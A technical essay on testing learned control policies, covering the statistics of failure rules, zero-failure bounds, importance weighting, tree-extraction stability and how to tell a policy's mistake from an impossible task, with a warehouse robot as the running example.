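A reader who sees only "90% precision" can't tell whether it comes from 20 flagged test episodes or 200, and the estimate is much less certain with 20. If a rule flags 20 episodes and 18 fail, an exact 95% confidence interval for its precision runs from roughly 68% to 99%. The lower end is the precision at which 18 or more failures in 20 would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and the upper end is the precision at which 18 or fewer would. With 180 failures in 200 flagged episodes, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%.

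Tests on real robots are often small. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) predicted how often two robot policies would grasp objects under twelve changed conditions, such as red lighting or a higher table. They then ran each policy at least 20 times per condition. The predictions were off by 10 percentage points on average for one policy and 19 for the other, and the paper notes that 19 is roughly the noise to expect from 20 trials. For example, if a robot succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the exact interval for its success rate is 27% to 73%.

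For the episodes that a rule doesn't flag, the usual hope is to see no failures at all. If each of them fails with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n

If 300 tests produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below about 1%, and it takes about 3,000 such tests to lower that limit to 0.1%. In the warehouse, about 0.4% of unflagged episodes fail, so a team that tested 300 of them would have about a 30% chance of seeing no failures. The team could then conclude only that the rate was probably below 1%.

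Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. They ran 2,000 random simulations of another vehicle cutting in, with random errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. There were no collisions, so the upper limit on the collision rate is 0.15%, or about one in 670. Targeted searches then found collisions in the same scenario. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports 238 verified failures across a set of robot tasks. Two tasks accounted for 61.8% of the failures and one had none, but the paper warns that this doesn't mean that task's failure probability is zero.

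The limit of 3 ÷ n depends on the tests being independent. Suppose the team's 3,000 warehouse episodes come from 100 shifts, and the 30 episodes in each shift have nearly the same floor, loads and lighting. In the worst case this is equivalent to 100 tests, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates that when an assessor isn't sure the tests are independent, adding more tests without failures eventually lowers confidence in the limit, because tests that repeat one another are also likely to produce an unbroken run of successes. A few failures, with no two in a row, can let confidence grow again.

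The team also has to finalize the rule before the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who adjust a system's settings so that it will pass this kind of test. An engineer can similarly widen a failure rule until it covers every failure in the log. The log then contains no unflagged failures, but only because the engineer fitted the rule to that log. The limit applies to episodes collected after the rule is final.

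### Why failures found by search give no failure rate

Warner and colleagues used two methods to search for sensor errors that make the truck collide. Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary to choose these errors, and 94.6% of its 300 test runs ended in a collision. The other method trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, and 3.1% of its 300 runs ended in a collision. Neither figure is the truck's failure rate. The adversary's collisions relied on much less likely sensor errors than the generative model's, so many of those collisions would hardly ever occur in use.

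To estimate a failure rate from such runs, a tester has to give each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the run in ordinary use ÷ probability of the run in the search

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of episodes. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 warehouse episodes and puts a heavy load on a wet floor in half of them, although only 1.5% of ordinary episodes are like that. The policy fails 200 times in the wet-floor half and twice in the other, so the unweighted rate is 20.2%. Each failure's weight is its condition's share of ordinary episodes divided by its share of test episodes, which is 0.015 ÷ 0.5 = 0.03 for the wet-floor half and 0.985 ÷ 0.5 = 1.97 for the other. The corrected estimate is therefore (200 × 0.03 + 2 × 1.97) ÷ 1,000, or about 1%.

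The two failures outside the flagged region account for 40% of that estimate, and a third failure there would raise it to 1.2%. The tester has 202 failures but still knows little about the unflagged region, because only two of them come from there. The tester also has to know how likely the search was to produce each run. This is easy in the warehouse example, but a genetic algorithm such as STARLA's doesn't provide that probability. Weighting also cannot correct for situations that the search never tries. It is usually simpler to use the search to find a rule and a separate random sample to measure it.

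### Choosing among many rules

A rule that an engineer picks because it scored best will usually score lower on new data. Suppose the engineer tests 1,000 rules that are unrelated to failure, and each has a 5% chance of passing a significance test. About 50 will pass. If 10% of episodes fail and each rule flags 20 episodes at random, a typical rule flags two failures, but the best of the 1,000 has about a 91% chance of flagging at least seven. Its measured precision would then be at least 35%, while its true precision is 10%.

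An engineer who fits a tree may never notice how many candidates the algorithm tried. With 20 features and 50 possible cut-offs for each, it considers 1,000 splits at the root alone, and those splits form almost 500,000 possible pairs.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 candidate rules, the threshold becomes 0.005%, and the chance of accepting even one worthless rule is at most 5%. This is so strict that many real rules fail. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (2011) describes an alternative, the holdout approach. The engineer divides the data in two, finds promising rules in one part and tests only those rules on the other. If 50 rules get through the first stage, the threshold in the second is 5% ÷ 50, or 0.1%.

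The drawback is that each part contains only about half the cases. Suppose a rule has a real precision of 40% when 10% of all episodes fail, and it flags ten episodes in each part, four of which fail. A worthless rule would do at least this well 1.3% of the time, so the rule passes the first stage but not the second. It would also miss the Bonferroni threshold if tested on all 20 episodes together. An engineer with a simulator can avoid this loss by running another 50 episodes that meet the rule's conditions. About 20 of them should fail, far more than chance could plausibly produce.

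*SubROC* (2025) applies the holdout idea to groups of cases in which a classifier does unusually badly or well. It compares each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class mix. It then limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted groups, which is less strict than trying to avoid any false findings at all. This weaker guarantee is usually enough for a tester looking for weak spots.

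Correcting for multiple tests can change whether a result is significant, even when there are only a few tests. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines models that give a set of possible answers meant to include the right one with a stated frequency. On one task, regular retraining raised how often the set included the right answer by 18.9 percentage points. The p-value was 0.036, which passes a 5% test, but it rose to 0.11 after correction for the three tasks on which the models had done badly.

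Some results from earlier sections already meet this standard. Kim and colleagues measured their failure rules on newly generated images, so the search for rules can't have inflated those scores. Ahmed and colleagues checked their feature names on new episodes. They also required the evidence for each name to come from several episodes and limited how much any one episode could supply, which guards against counting one unusual run many times.

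### New environments

When a rule passes a fresh test, the result covers only one policy in one environment. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several things that can change: the situations in which episodes start, how the environment responds to actions, how rewards work, what the agent observes, and how the policy runs (for instance, with its outputs rounded to save computing power).

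If only the mix of starting situations changes, some scores may stay the same while others change. Suppose the warehouse takes on a customer with heavier goods, so that heavy loads on wet floors rise from 1.5% to 6% of episodes. If the failure rates inside and outside the flagged region don't change, precision is still 40% and about 0.4% of unflagged episodes still fail. But recall rises from 60% to 86%, because more of the failures now happen where the rule applies. The overall failure rate almost triples, from 1% to 2.8%.

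A change in how the floor, the robot or its sensors behave is harder to handle, because the failure rates inside and outside the region may change too. Small changes don't always matter. Warner and colleagues tested the adversary they had trained on the truck in two new scenarios, where the other vehicle cut in 5 meters nearer or farther away. All 100 runs in each scenario ended in a collision, so the weakness wasn't specific to the original distance.

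Xu and colleagues tested larger changes. When the car had to park in spaces that were missing from the training data, their predictor's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.63. The AUROC of a simpler neural network that used only the starting conditions fell from 0.68 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Starting positions outside the usual range hardly affected the main predictor, which still scored 0.81.

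Moving to a different simulator can also change the results. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) tested a pedestrian detection system in two commercial driving simulators. Of 236 unsafe scenarios found in one simulator, 24 were safe in the other because the distances between car and pedestrian had changed. Verdicts often differed when scenarios from the second simulator were run in the first. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) therefore counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. An engineer could apply the same filter before fitting a tree, so that the rules don't describe the quirks of one simulator. But the filter can keep a false failure if the simulators share a simplification, and it discards any real failure that only one of them reproduces.

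### Retrained policies

Developers often retrain a policy after its failures have been described, sometimes because of the description. Xu and colleagues measured how much the failures then change. Their data came from logs recorded while each agent was still learning, so they ran the finished agent again from the same starting conditions. The first column below looks reassuring, but the other two do not. Those two can be calculated from the reported failure rates and numbers of changes.

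| Task | Outcomes that changed | Logged failures that now succeed | Current failures logged as successes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parking | 2.0% | about 61% | about 31% |
| Humanoid | 7.9% | about 59% | about 57% |
| Track driving | 10.0% | about 38% | about 44% |

Only 2% of parking outcomes changed, because most episodes succeeded both times, but three in five of the logged failures became successes. Some of these changes are probably chance, because each starting condition was run only once with the finished agent and outcomes can vary between runs. Chance alone would produce about as many changes in each direction. That fits the humanoid, where 439 failures became successes and 406 successes became failures. In parking, 71 failures became successes and only 20 successes became failures, so the parking agent had probably improved.

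Even so, predictors fitted to the old outcomes ranked the new ones almost as well as the old. AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.82 on parking and hardly changed on the other two tasks. A broad description of where an agent tends to fail may therefore stay accurate longer than a list of the exact cases in which it failed.

Retraining aimed at particular weaknesses has a larger effect. One of the grasping policies that Majumdar and colleagues tested succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions but only about 10% of the time with a different table height. They collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst (blue lighting, a blue table background and the changed table height). Retraining raised success two- to sevenfold in these conditions and two- to fivefold with other lighting and background colors, for which they had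 collected no new demonstrations. An operator still using the old description would have kept the robot out of conditions it could now handle much better.

In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) found a similar change. They trained a second network to predict which changes in lighting, color or objects would make a robot fail. On 21 variations it had not seen, the network was right 61% to 80% of the time, depending on the task. When they retrained a lifting policy on the failures the network ranked highest, the policy's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 92.8%, and most of the earlier weaknesses shrank. Patterns of failure also differed between policies.

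Policies trained on the same data can still fail in different ways. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares six such policies, all trained to handle a bowl. One missed the bowl nine times during the evaluation, while three never missed it. On this evidence, a rule about missed bowls would have been useful for the first policy but not for those three.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, tested a learned failure monitor on a policy it wasn't trained on. The monitor uses camera images and the robot's proposed actions, so it works with any policy that supplies them. Half of its score depends on avoiding false alarms in successful runs, and the other half on catching failures, with more credit for early alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm would score 0.5.

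| Policy being monitored | Monitor trained on the same policy | Monitor trained on the other policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| π0 | 0.780 | 0.746 |
| OpenVLA | 0.701 | 0.629 |

The monitor's advantage over 0.5 shrank by about an eighth in the first case and by more than a third in the second. New tasks were even harder. When Liu and colleagues left three of the ten tasks out of the training data, the monitor for OpenVLA scored only 0.568 on those three, even though they had used successful runs of them to set its alarm thresholds.

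A team can use software that detects changes in the incoming data to decide when to test again, but not to estimate how much the scores have dropped. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, three standard detection methods found a change on all eight tasks, but the size of the change they reported was almost unrelated to the loss of reliability, with correlations of 0.19 or less. To measure the drop, a team therefore needs new episodes from both the region the rule flags and the region it doesn't. To support a 0.1% limit on the failure rate in the unflagged region again, the team needs another 3,000 independent episodes without a failure, unless it can show that the earlier episodes still apply to the new policy.

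### When people act on the rule

A rule can also become less accurate because people use it. Suppose the warehouse rule counts any load over 20 kg as heavy, and packers start removing a few items to get loads just under the limit. The 1,500 episodes that the rule used to flag are now unflagged. If 30% of them still end in failure, the rule misses these 450 failures as well as the 400 it already missed. It then catches no failures, and the failure rate among unflagged episodes rises from 0.4% to 0.85%, even though the robot and the floor haven't changed.

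If an operator takes over every flagged episode, the log no longer shows whether the robot would have failed. Engineers then can't update their estimate of the rule's precision, so the rule may stay in force long after retraining has fixed the weakness. A tree fitted to the new log could mark heavy loads on wet floors as safe, because every such episode ended well under human control. Engineers can reduce this risk by recording each takeover and leaving those episodes out of the tree's training data. To find out whether the robot still fails, they can run flagged cases in simulation, or let it handle a small random share of them in an empty aisle with unbreakable goods.

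## Would the same rules come out a second time?

An engineer who collects new episodes from the same policy and fits another tree may get different rules. At each node, the algorithm picks the split with the best score, however narrow the lead. Changing a few cases can put another split ahead, and the splits below it then divide different groups of cases.

### How one episode can change a tree

Suppose the warehouse log contains 100 episodes with heavy loads, of which 30 failed. It records whether the floor was wet and whether it was after 6 p.m., when the cleaners mop. The two usually go together:

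| | Episodes | Failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wet floor, after 6 p.m. | 32 | 23 |
| Wet floor, before 6 p.m. | 8 | 3 |
| Dry floor, after 6 p.m. | 8 | 2 |
| Dry floor, before 6 p.m. | 52 | 2 |

Splitting by floor gives a weighted Gini index (a measure of how mixed the groups are) of 0.257. Splitting by time gives 0.279, so the algorithm chooses the floor. If the sample had contained one fewer failure on a wet floor before 6 p.m. and one more on a dry floor after 6 p.m., the scores would have been 0.271 for the floor and 0.265 for the time, and the algorithm would have chosen the time. This difference of one episode in 100 would have changed the rule from "heavy load and wet floor" to "heavy load and after 6 p.m."

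The rest of the tree may change as well. In the first tree, the next split divides 40 episodes on wet floors. In the second, it divides 41 evening episodes, nine of them on dry floors, so a different question may score best.

Even so, the two rules give the same prediction for 84 of the 100 episodes.

### Stable predictions and stable structure

Repeated extractions can agree in their predictions but differ in their structure, meaning the features and cut-offs in the tree. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) compares 20 trees per dataset before and after an improvement in the settings. The better settings reduced the spread of the prediction error by 22% but made the trees' structures hardly more alike.

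*Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) measures the stability of a tree's predictions separately from the stability of the features it uses. It compares ordinary decision trees with single trees built to represent a random forest. Both kinds of tree made about equally stable predictions, but the features in the ordinary trees varied much more from one part of the data to another. The ordinary trees always used the two features that the forest used most, never used the two it used least, and used the others only some of the time.

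Two trees with different structures can contain the same rule. One may test the load first and the other the floor, but both can include the rule "heavy load and wet floor". Engineers should therefore compare the rules and the cases they cover, as well as the structure of the trees.

For handovers and for limits on where the robot may run, the predictions matter most. If a second rule flags the same episodes as the first, operators get the same alarms and the same failures remain unflagged. But overall agreement is a poor measure of this when a rule flags few episodes. Two rules that each flag 1,500 of 100,000 episodes agree on at least 97% of them, even if no episode is flagged by both. A better measure is

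overlap = episodes that both rules flag ÷ episodes that at least one rule flags

The overlap is zero in that case. For the floor and time rules it is 32 ÷ 48, or 67%.

Structure matters when people act on the wording of a rule. Approvers reading a tree, engineers looking for something to repair and managers writing working instructions all rely on the features the rule names. A manager would ban heavy loads in the evening if given the time rule, but whenever the floor was wet if given the floor rule. Testers depend least on either kind of stability, since they can run episodes in the regions that both rules flag.

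### Generating enough data to repeat a split

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, argue that how stable a tree must be depends on its purpose. When the tree makes the decisions itself, its structure explains them even if that structure is partly due to chance, but when people use the tree to explain another model, the explanation should be reproducible.

To make the structure more repeatable, their method generates new cases at each node, as TREPAN does, and has the complex model label them. They call this model the teacher, and in their experiments it is a random forest. Their method creates the new cases by slightly changing observed ones, then tests whether a second sample of the same size would lead to the same split.

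Suppose the best split beats a rival by a gap g in the Gini index, measured on n cases. The test calculates

z = g ÷ √(2v ÷ n)

where v describes how much the gap varies from case to case. The factor of 2 is needed because chance affects both the current sample and the second one. A z of 1.28 means a 10% chance that the second sample would favor the rival. If z is lower than that, the method estimates how many cases it needs:

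new n = n × (1.28 ÷ z)²

With 1,000 cases and a 30% chance of a different choice, z is 0.52 and the method needs about 6,000 cases. It needs about 26,000 if the chance is 40%, and about 2.6 million if the chance is 49%. The estimated gap changes as cases are added, so the method may have to enlarge the sample several times.

A node usually has many possible splits. The method adds up the chances that each of the other splits would beat the leading one, and it keeps drawing cases until the total is below the chosen limit. It drops clearly inferior splits along the way. If it reaches its cap on the number of cases per node, it takes the split that is leading at that point.

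Zhou and colleagues first tried this on simulated data with five features and an almost tree-shaped pattern, which should be an easy case. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new cases on average, and raising the cap from 10,000 to a million cases per node hardly changed this. To test stability, they extracted a tree from the same forest 100 times at each cap. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the cap was a million, although agreement alone would have given little reason to go beyond 10,000.

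They also applied the method to an 88-question screening survey for severe depression, using answers from 836 people. The extracted tree uses at most five answers per person and matches the forest's prediction about 90% of the time. With a cap of 500,000 cases per split, the most common tree structure appeared in 86 of 100 repetitions.

The comparison method built trees from a fixed sample nine times the size of the training data. The table shows how many different tree structures each method produced in 100 repetitions.

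| Dataset | Structures, fixed sample | Structures, growing sample | Most common structure, growing sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Depression survey | 100 | 6 | 86 times |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 times |
| Car | 70 | 41 | 13 times |
| Climate model crashes | 100 | 4 | 86 times |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 times |
| Cardiotocography | 100 | 9 | 68 times |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 times |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 times |

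The fixed-sample trees agreed with the forest about as often as the others did, roughly 80% of the time or more. Their fidelity therefore did not indicate that repeating the extraction would almost certainly produce a different tree.

The growing sample helped on every dataset, but on four of the eight the most common structure appeared in 30 repetitions or fewer. This is partly because a structure recurs only if every split does. A full tree with six layers has 31 splits, so if each had an independent 90% chance of recurring, the whole tree would recur only about 4% of the time. Any change in a cut-off also counts as a new structure, even a change from 20.0 kg to 20.1 kg, which would make no difference to a warehouse manager.

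The method suits policy surrogates better than failure rules, because each label for a failure rule requires simulating a whole episode. A million episodes may be enough to settle only one split, and at ten seconds each they would take one simulator about 116 days.

### What convergence guarantees

Bastani, Bastani and Kim give a more reassuring theoretical result in *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*. Their method fits a probability distribution to the original inputs, draws n new inputs from it at each node and labels them with the complex model. They compare the resulting tree with the "exact tree", which the same greedy algorithm would grow if it could calculate every score over the whole distribution instead of a sample.

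They prove that for any ε and δ above zero, some n is large enough that

P(extracted tree and exact tree agree on a random input) ≥ 1 − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, with ε = 1% and δ = 5%, at least 95% of extractions would agree with the exact tree on at least 99% of inputs. The proof has three main conditions:

- The inputs stay within fixed limits, and their probability density is continuous and bounded.
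- Each node has a single best split and each leaf a single most common label, with no exact ties.
- The size of the tree is fixed in advance.

The first condition is reasonable for measurements such as speed, and a separate theorem covers yes/no features. The second fails, for instance, if a log records the load in both kilograms and pounds, because the two splits then always tie. That tie would be harmless, since either split gives the same predictions.

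Near-ties are a bigger practical problem. They satisfy the condition, so a large enough sample exists, but the theorem doesn't give the required n, which may be more than an engineer can collect. The theorem for yes/no features gives a bound on the sample size that grows with 1 ÷ Δ², where Δ is the smallest lead of a best split over the next-best split, so halving Δ quadruples the bound. Zhou and colleagues' formula has the same relationship between gap and sample size, so the two papers are compatible.

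Convergence also doesn't guarantee high fidelity, because the extracted tree approaches the exact tree, not the complex model. With d yes/no features, a tree may need up to 2ᵈ leaves to reproduce a model exactly, which is about a million leaves for 20 features. People in Bastani and colleagues' user studies found trees with more than 32 leaves hard to reason with.

In earlier work, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted a 31-node tree from a Cart-Pole policy. The tree chose the same action as the policy in 86.8% of test states. Unlimited queries would bring the extracted tree closer to the exact 31-node tree, but the theorem doesn't rule out that the exact tree disagrees with the policy just as often.

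The extra queries were still worthwhile. An ordinary CART tree of the same size, fitted without them, had 83.8% fidelity but received a reward of only 35.6 when it controlled the cart. The tree fitted with the extra queries received 190, close to the policy's 200.

### Variation that more queries do not remove

Both results assume one fixed model and one fixed way of generating inputs. Zhou and colleagues note that they did not test whether a teacher trained on a different sample would lead to a different tree. Retraining a policy raises the same problem, because no number of queries to the old policy can show what the new one will do.

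Differences between trees can reflect differences between the models they came from. In 2017 experiments, Bastani and colleagues trained models on ten random splits of each dataset and extracted a tree from every model. For models predicting student grades, gender appeared in seven of the ten trees. Changing a student's recorded gender shifted the predicted grade by an average of 0.49 points out of 20 in the models behind those seven trees, compared with 0.25 in the other three models. The trees differed partly because the models relied on gender to different degrees.

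They found a similar pattern in ten neural networks that predicted the origin of wines. Five of the networks performed well and five badly. The feature "chlorides" appeared near the top of almost all the trees for the poor networks, but never near the top for the good ones.

An engineer can check whether a new rule reflects a change in the policy by extracting several trees from each version. If trees from the same version agree but trees from different versions don't, the policy has probably changed. If trees from the same version differ as much as trees from different versions, the new rule may be due to sampling.

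Several other choices can also change the rules:

- **The search for failures.** STARLA's genetic algorithm can find different failures each time it runs. Zolfagharian and colleagues reported median precision and recall over 20 searches, but similar scores don't show that the searches led to similar rules.
- **The features.** A tree can split only on recorded features, so adding or removing a column in the log can change the rules.
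- **The tree's settings.** According to *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, deeper trees are less stable because finer groups are more sensitive to noise. It also found the Gini index clearly more stable than entropy, another common splitting score, with equal performance.
- **The states used for extraction.** A seven-node tree for the Cart-Pole policy moved the cart right only if the pole's angle was at least −0.071 and its velocity at least −0.286. Bastani and colleagues attribute this lopsided rule to the cart's early drift to the left, which left the states where it moves right relatively unexplored. A policy that drifted the other way might produce a mirrored rule.

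An engineer can measure the effect of each choice by repeating the whole extraction with that choice changed and everything else kept the same.

### Resampling tests for failure rules

Scenario discovery, a method from public planning, already has tests for whether a rule would recur. Analysts simulate a plan under many combinations of uncertain conditions, mark the runs in which it performs badly, and look for a box of conditions that contains many of them. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, judges these boxes by their coverage (recall), density (precision), and ease of interpretation.

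The usual algorithm is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method. It starts with a box around all the cases and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one side, which produces a series of smaller and usually denser boxes from which the analyst picks one. PRIM is also sensitive to its settings. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) shows, in an example with 110 simulated runs, that PRIM removes different slices from the same data under two scoring formulas.

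Bryant and Lempert's 2010 paper on scenario discovery describes two tests, which Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery* summarizes. The resampling test checks whether the results are reproducible. The quasi-p-value test estimates the probability that the algorithm restricted a variable by chance.

Kwakkel's *Source code for emat.workbench.analysis.prim* provides a version of both. The resampling test draws half of the cases at random and runs PRIM on them. It then selects the box in the new series whose coverage is closest to the original box's, and records which variables that box restricts. It does the same for density. By default, it repeats this ten times.

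EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* applies the tests to Bryant and Lempert's own data, which come from simulations of a plan for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. The plan's costs were unacceptably high in 89 of the 882 cases, and these are the cases of interest. The chosen box restricts the first four variables below and has 75% coverage and 77% density.

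| Variable | Share of resamples that restrict it |
|---|---:|
| Total biomass | 100% |
| Demand elasticity | 100% |
| Biomass backstop price | 100% |
| Cellulosic cost | 90% |
| Cellulosic yield | 20% |
| Electricity coproduction | 20% |
| Feedstock distribution | 0% |
| Oil elasticity | 0% |
| Oil supply shift | 0% |

The restriction on cellulosic cost looks reliable here, but its quasi-p-value is 0.157. Without it, the box contains 95 cases, 68 of them of interest (a density of 71.6%), and adding it leaves 87 cases, 67 of them of interest. If the restriction made no difference, each of those 87 cases would have a 71.6% chance of being of interest, and 67 or more would be of interest about 16% of the time. The example therefore drops the restriction.

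A condition can recur often and still be due to chance because the resamples are not independent. Two random halves of a dataset share about half their cases, so a coincidence in the full data tends to appear in both. Ten repetitions also give only a rough estimate of the recurrence rate. Even if the resamples were independent, nine recurrences out of ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%.

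Engineers could adapt the test to failure rules as follows:

1. Draw half of the episodes at random, keeping episodes from the same shift together.
2. Fit a new tree with the same settings.
3. Find the new failure rule that overlaps most with the original one on a separate, fixed set of episodes.
4. Record the overlap and the new rule's features and cut-offs.
5. Repeat this at least 100 times.

Step 3 uses overlap because a tree can have several failure rules, and two rules with the same recall may cover different failures. Recording the cut-offs matters because Kwakkel's test counts only whether a variable is restricted, so a rule for loads over 20 kg and one for loads over 35 kg would count as the same result.

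Suppose the load appears in the rules from 99 of 100 resamples, the wet floor in 62 and the time of day in 38. The engineer can be fairly confident that the load belongs in the rule, but can't tell which of the other two does. The most useful new episodes are those for which the two candidate rules make different predictions, namely heavy loads on wet floors before 6 p.m. and heavy loads on dry floors after 6 p.m. The original log had only eight episodes of each kind, but with a simulator the engineer can run a few hundred more of both.

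Resampled trees can also show how stable the prediction is for a single case. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) separates the variation within a leaf of a fixed tree from the variation caused by changes in the tree's structure. It estimates the second by training many trees on resampled data and comparing their predictions for the same input. If 55 of 100 such trees flag a warehouse episode, the operator shouldn't treat the lack of a flag from any one tree as evidence that the episode is safe.

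## Does a rule locate the policy's mistake or only the situations where things go wrong?

A failure rule describes where failures happen, but it doesn't identify the decision that caused them. The warehouse rule about heavy loads on wet floors could be accurate for three different reasons:

- The robot makes a wrong decision. It drives too fast on wet floors and would arrive safely if it slowed down.
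- The robot is in a doomed state. It is already sliding toward a shelf when the rule applies, and no action can prevent the collision. Any mistake came earlier.
- The task is impossible. The load is too heavy for the brakes on a wet floor, so every policy would fail.

Each reason for failure calls for a different remedy. Retraining can correct a wrong decision. In a doomed state, it is too late for better actions or an operator's takeover to prevent the crash. If the task is impossible, the warehouse has to limit the load or buy a robot with better brakes.

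### What STARLA's example rule describes

STARLA's example rule for Cart-Pole flags episodes in which the cart is near the right-hand border and the pole leans strongly to the right. Zolfagharian and colleagues explain that the policy can then only push the cart over the border. On this reading, the mistake was an earlier decision that let the cart get there, but the rule contains no actions, so it can't identify that decision. The rule also requires a group of states to be absent from the episode. The cart still has room to recover in those states, so an engineer could start with the decisions that led failing episodes past them.

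However, the policy has "no choice" only if it must also keep the pole up, so whether a state is doomed depends on what counts as a failure. This study counted a fallen pole as a pass, so the policy might have avoided failure by pushing left and letting the pole fall, provided the cart could still stop in time. In that case, the last push to the right would be a wrong decision. The standard reward did not favor a fallen pole over crossing the border, because it includes no penalty for crossing.

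A rule can predict failure with high precision without locating the policy's mistake. Every episode that reaches a doomed state fails, so a tree fitted to produce the purest leaves will tend to split on conditions from late in the episode, after the mistake.

### Rules that describe impossible tests

*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) looks for rules about impossible tests. It calls a failure spurious if the test breaks the assumptions under which the system has to work, for instance by requiring an aircraft to climb with its nose pointing down. The paper studies conventional control and network software, not learned policies, but automatic test generators can produce impossible tests for either.

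One run of the autopilot simulation takes about half a minute, and one run of the network system takes about four and a half minutes. To save time, the method runs some tests and trains a surrogate to predict the results of others. Each test has a score, which is negative for a failure. Suppose the surrogate's typical error is 2. If it predicts a score of 8, the likely range is 6 to 10, so the method labels the test a pass without running it. If it predicts −1, the range of −3 to 1 includes both passes and failures, so the method runs the test and retrains the surrogate on the result. The method trains seven types of surrogate and always uses the one with the lowest error. RIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm, then produces if-then rules from all the labeled tests.

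The rules had an average accuracy of 83% over 16 requirements. The table compares them with rules learned from other ways of choosing tests.

| How the tests were chosen | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| With surrogates | 72% | 88% |
| Near the pass-fail boundary, found by a regression tree | 64% | 85% |
| Near the pass-fail boundary, found by logistic regression | 62% | 87% |
| At random | 57% | 83% |

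Jodat and colleagues scored all the rules on randomly generated tests, so the scores don't depend on an artificial half-and-half mixture like STARLA's. But random inputs from the full permitted range may not resemble ordinary use either.

They then checked whether the rules described real weaknesses. For the autopilot and the network system, they kept only rules that predicted failure with 100% confidence, and dropped any that another rule implied. This left 56 rules for the autopilot. One predicts that the aircraft won't reach its target altitude within 500 seconds if the pilot keeps the nose down and the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, a pilot who wants to climb must not do either, so this rule doesn't reveal a fault in the autopilot.

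The researchers confirmed in this way that 47 of the 56 rules described invalid inputs rather than weaknesses of the autopilot. They couldn't tell whether the other nine reflected real faults or more invalid inputs.

This proportion doesn't apply to failure rules in general, because Jodat and colleagues selected conditions under which every test failed. The warehouse rule has a precision of only 40%, so the robot often succeeds with a heavy load on a wet floor. The task is therefore less likely to be impossible under those conditions, although the failures could still come from the heaviest loads.

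For the network system, an expert with more than 25 years' experience approved all seven rules as descriptions of overload. Six matched limits the expert roughly knew. The expert hadn't known the seventh, that calls and video degrade when three classes of traffic together exceed 75% of their combined maximum. The program's source code confirmed that these three classes have priority over the rest. So a rule can be useful even when it describes an impossible task. Jodat and colleagues suggest using the autopilot rules as safeguards against pilot error, and a warehouse manager who sets load limits needs to know what the robot can't carry, whatever the reason.

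Many systems have no handbook to consult. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) describes an automatic check in which a search program tries sequences of actions in a simulator, looking for one that completes the task, without using the policy or its reward. The program only has to observe the state each sequence leads to, so it doesn't need the simulator's internal rules. If it finds a solution, the task was possible and the policy missed it. If it stops without finding one, the task may still have been possible. When outcomes are partly random, a sequence that worked once may have succeeded by luck.

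### A fault as a decision that gives up safety

In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) define a policy's mistake precisely. They call a state safe if some policy could guarantee that no failure ever follows, whatever the outcomes of its actions, and unsafe otherwise. A fault is a decision in a safe state that could lead directly to an unsafe one.

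In symbols, let V(s) be 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Every failed state has V(s) = 1. For all other states,

V(s) = minₐ maxₛ′ V(s′)

where s′ ranges over the possible outcomes of action a. The minimum means that the best available action counts, and the maximum means that its worst outcome counts. To calculate V, a program can start with 1 for failed states and 0 for all others, then apply the formula repeatedly until nothing changes.

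Suppose the warehouse robot moves 2 meters per step toward a shelf and needs 3 meters to stop.

| Distance to the shelf | Robot's action | Is the state safe? | Is the decision a fault? |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 8 m | Keep speed | Yes | No |
| 6 m | Keep speed | Yes | No |
| 4 m | Keep speed | Yes | Yes |
| 2 m | Brake | No | No |

The rule "at full speed less than 3 meters from the shelf" would predict the collision perfectly, but it applies only in the last row, where the robot is already doing the right thing. The robot's mistake was to keep its speed when it was 4 meters from the shelf.

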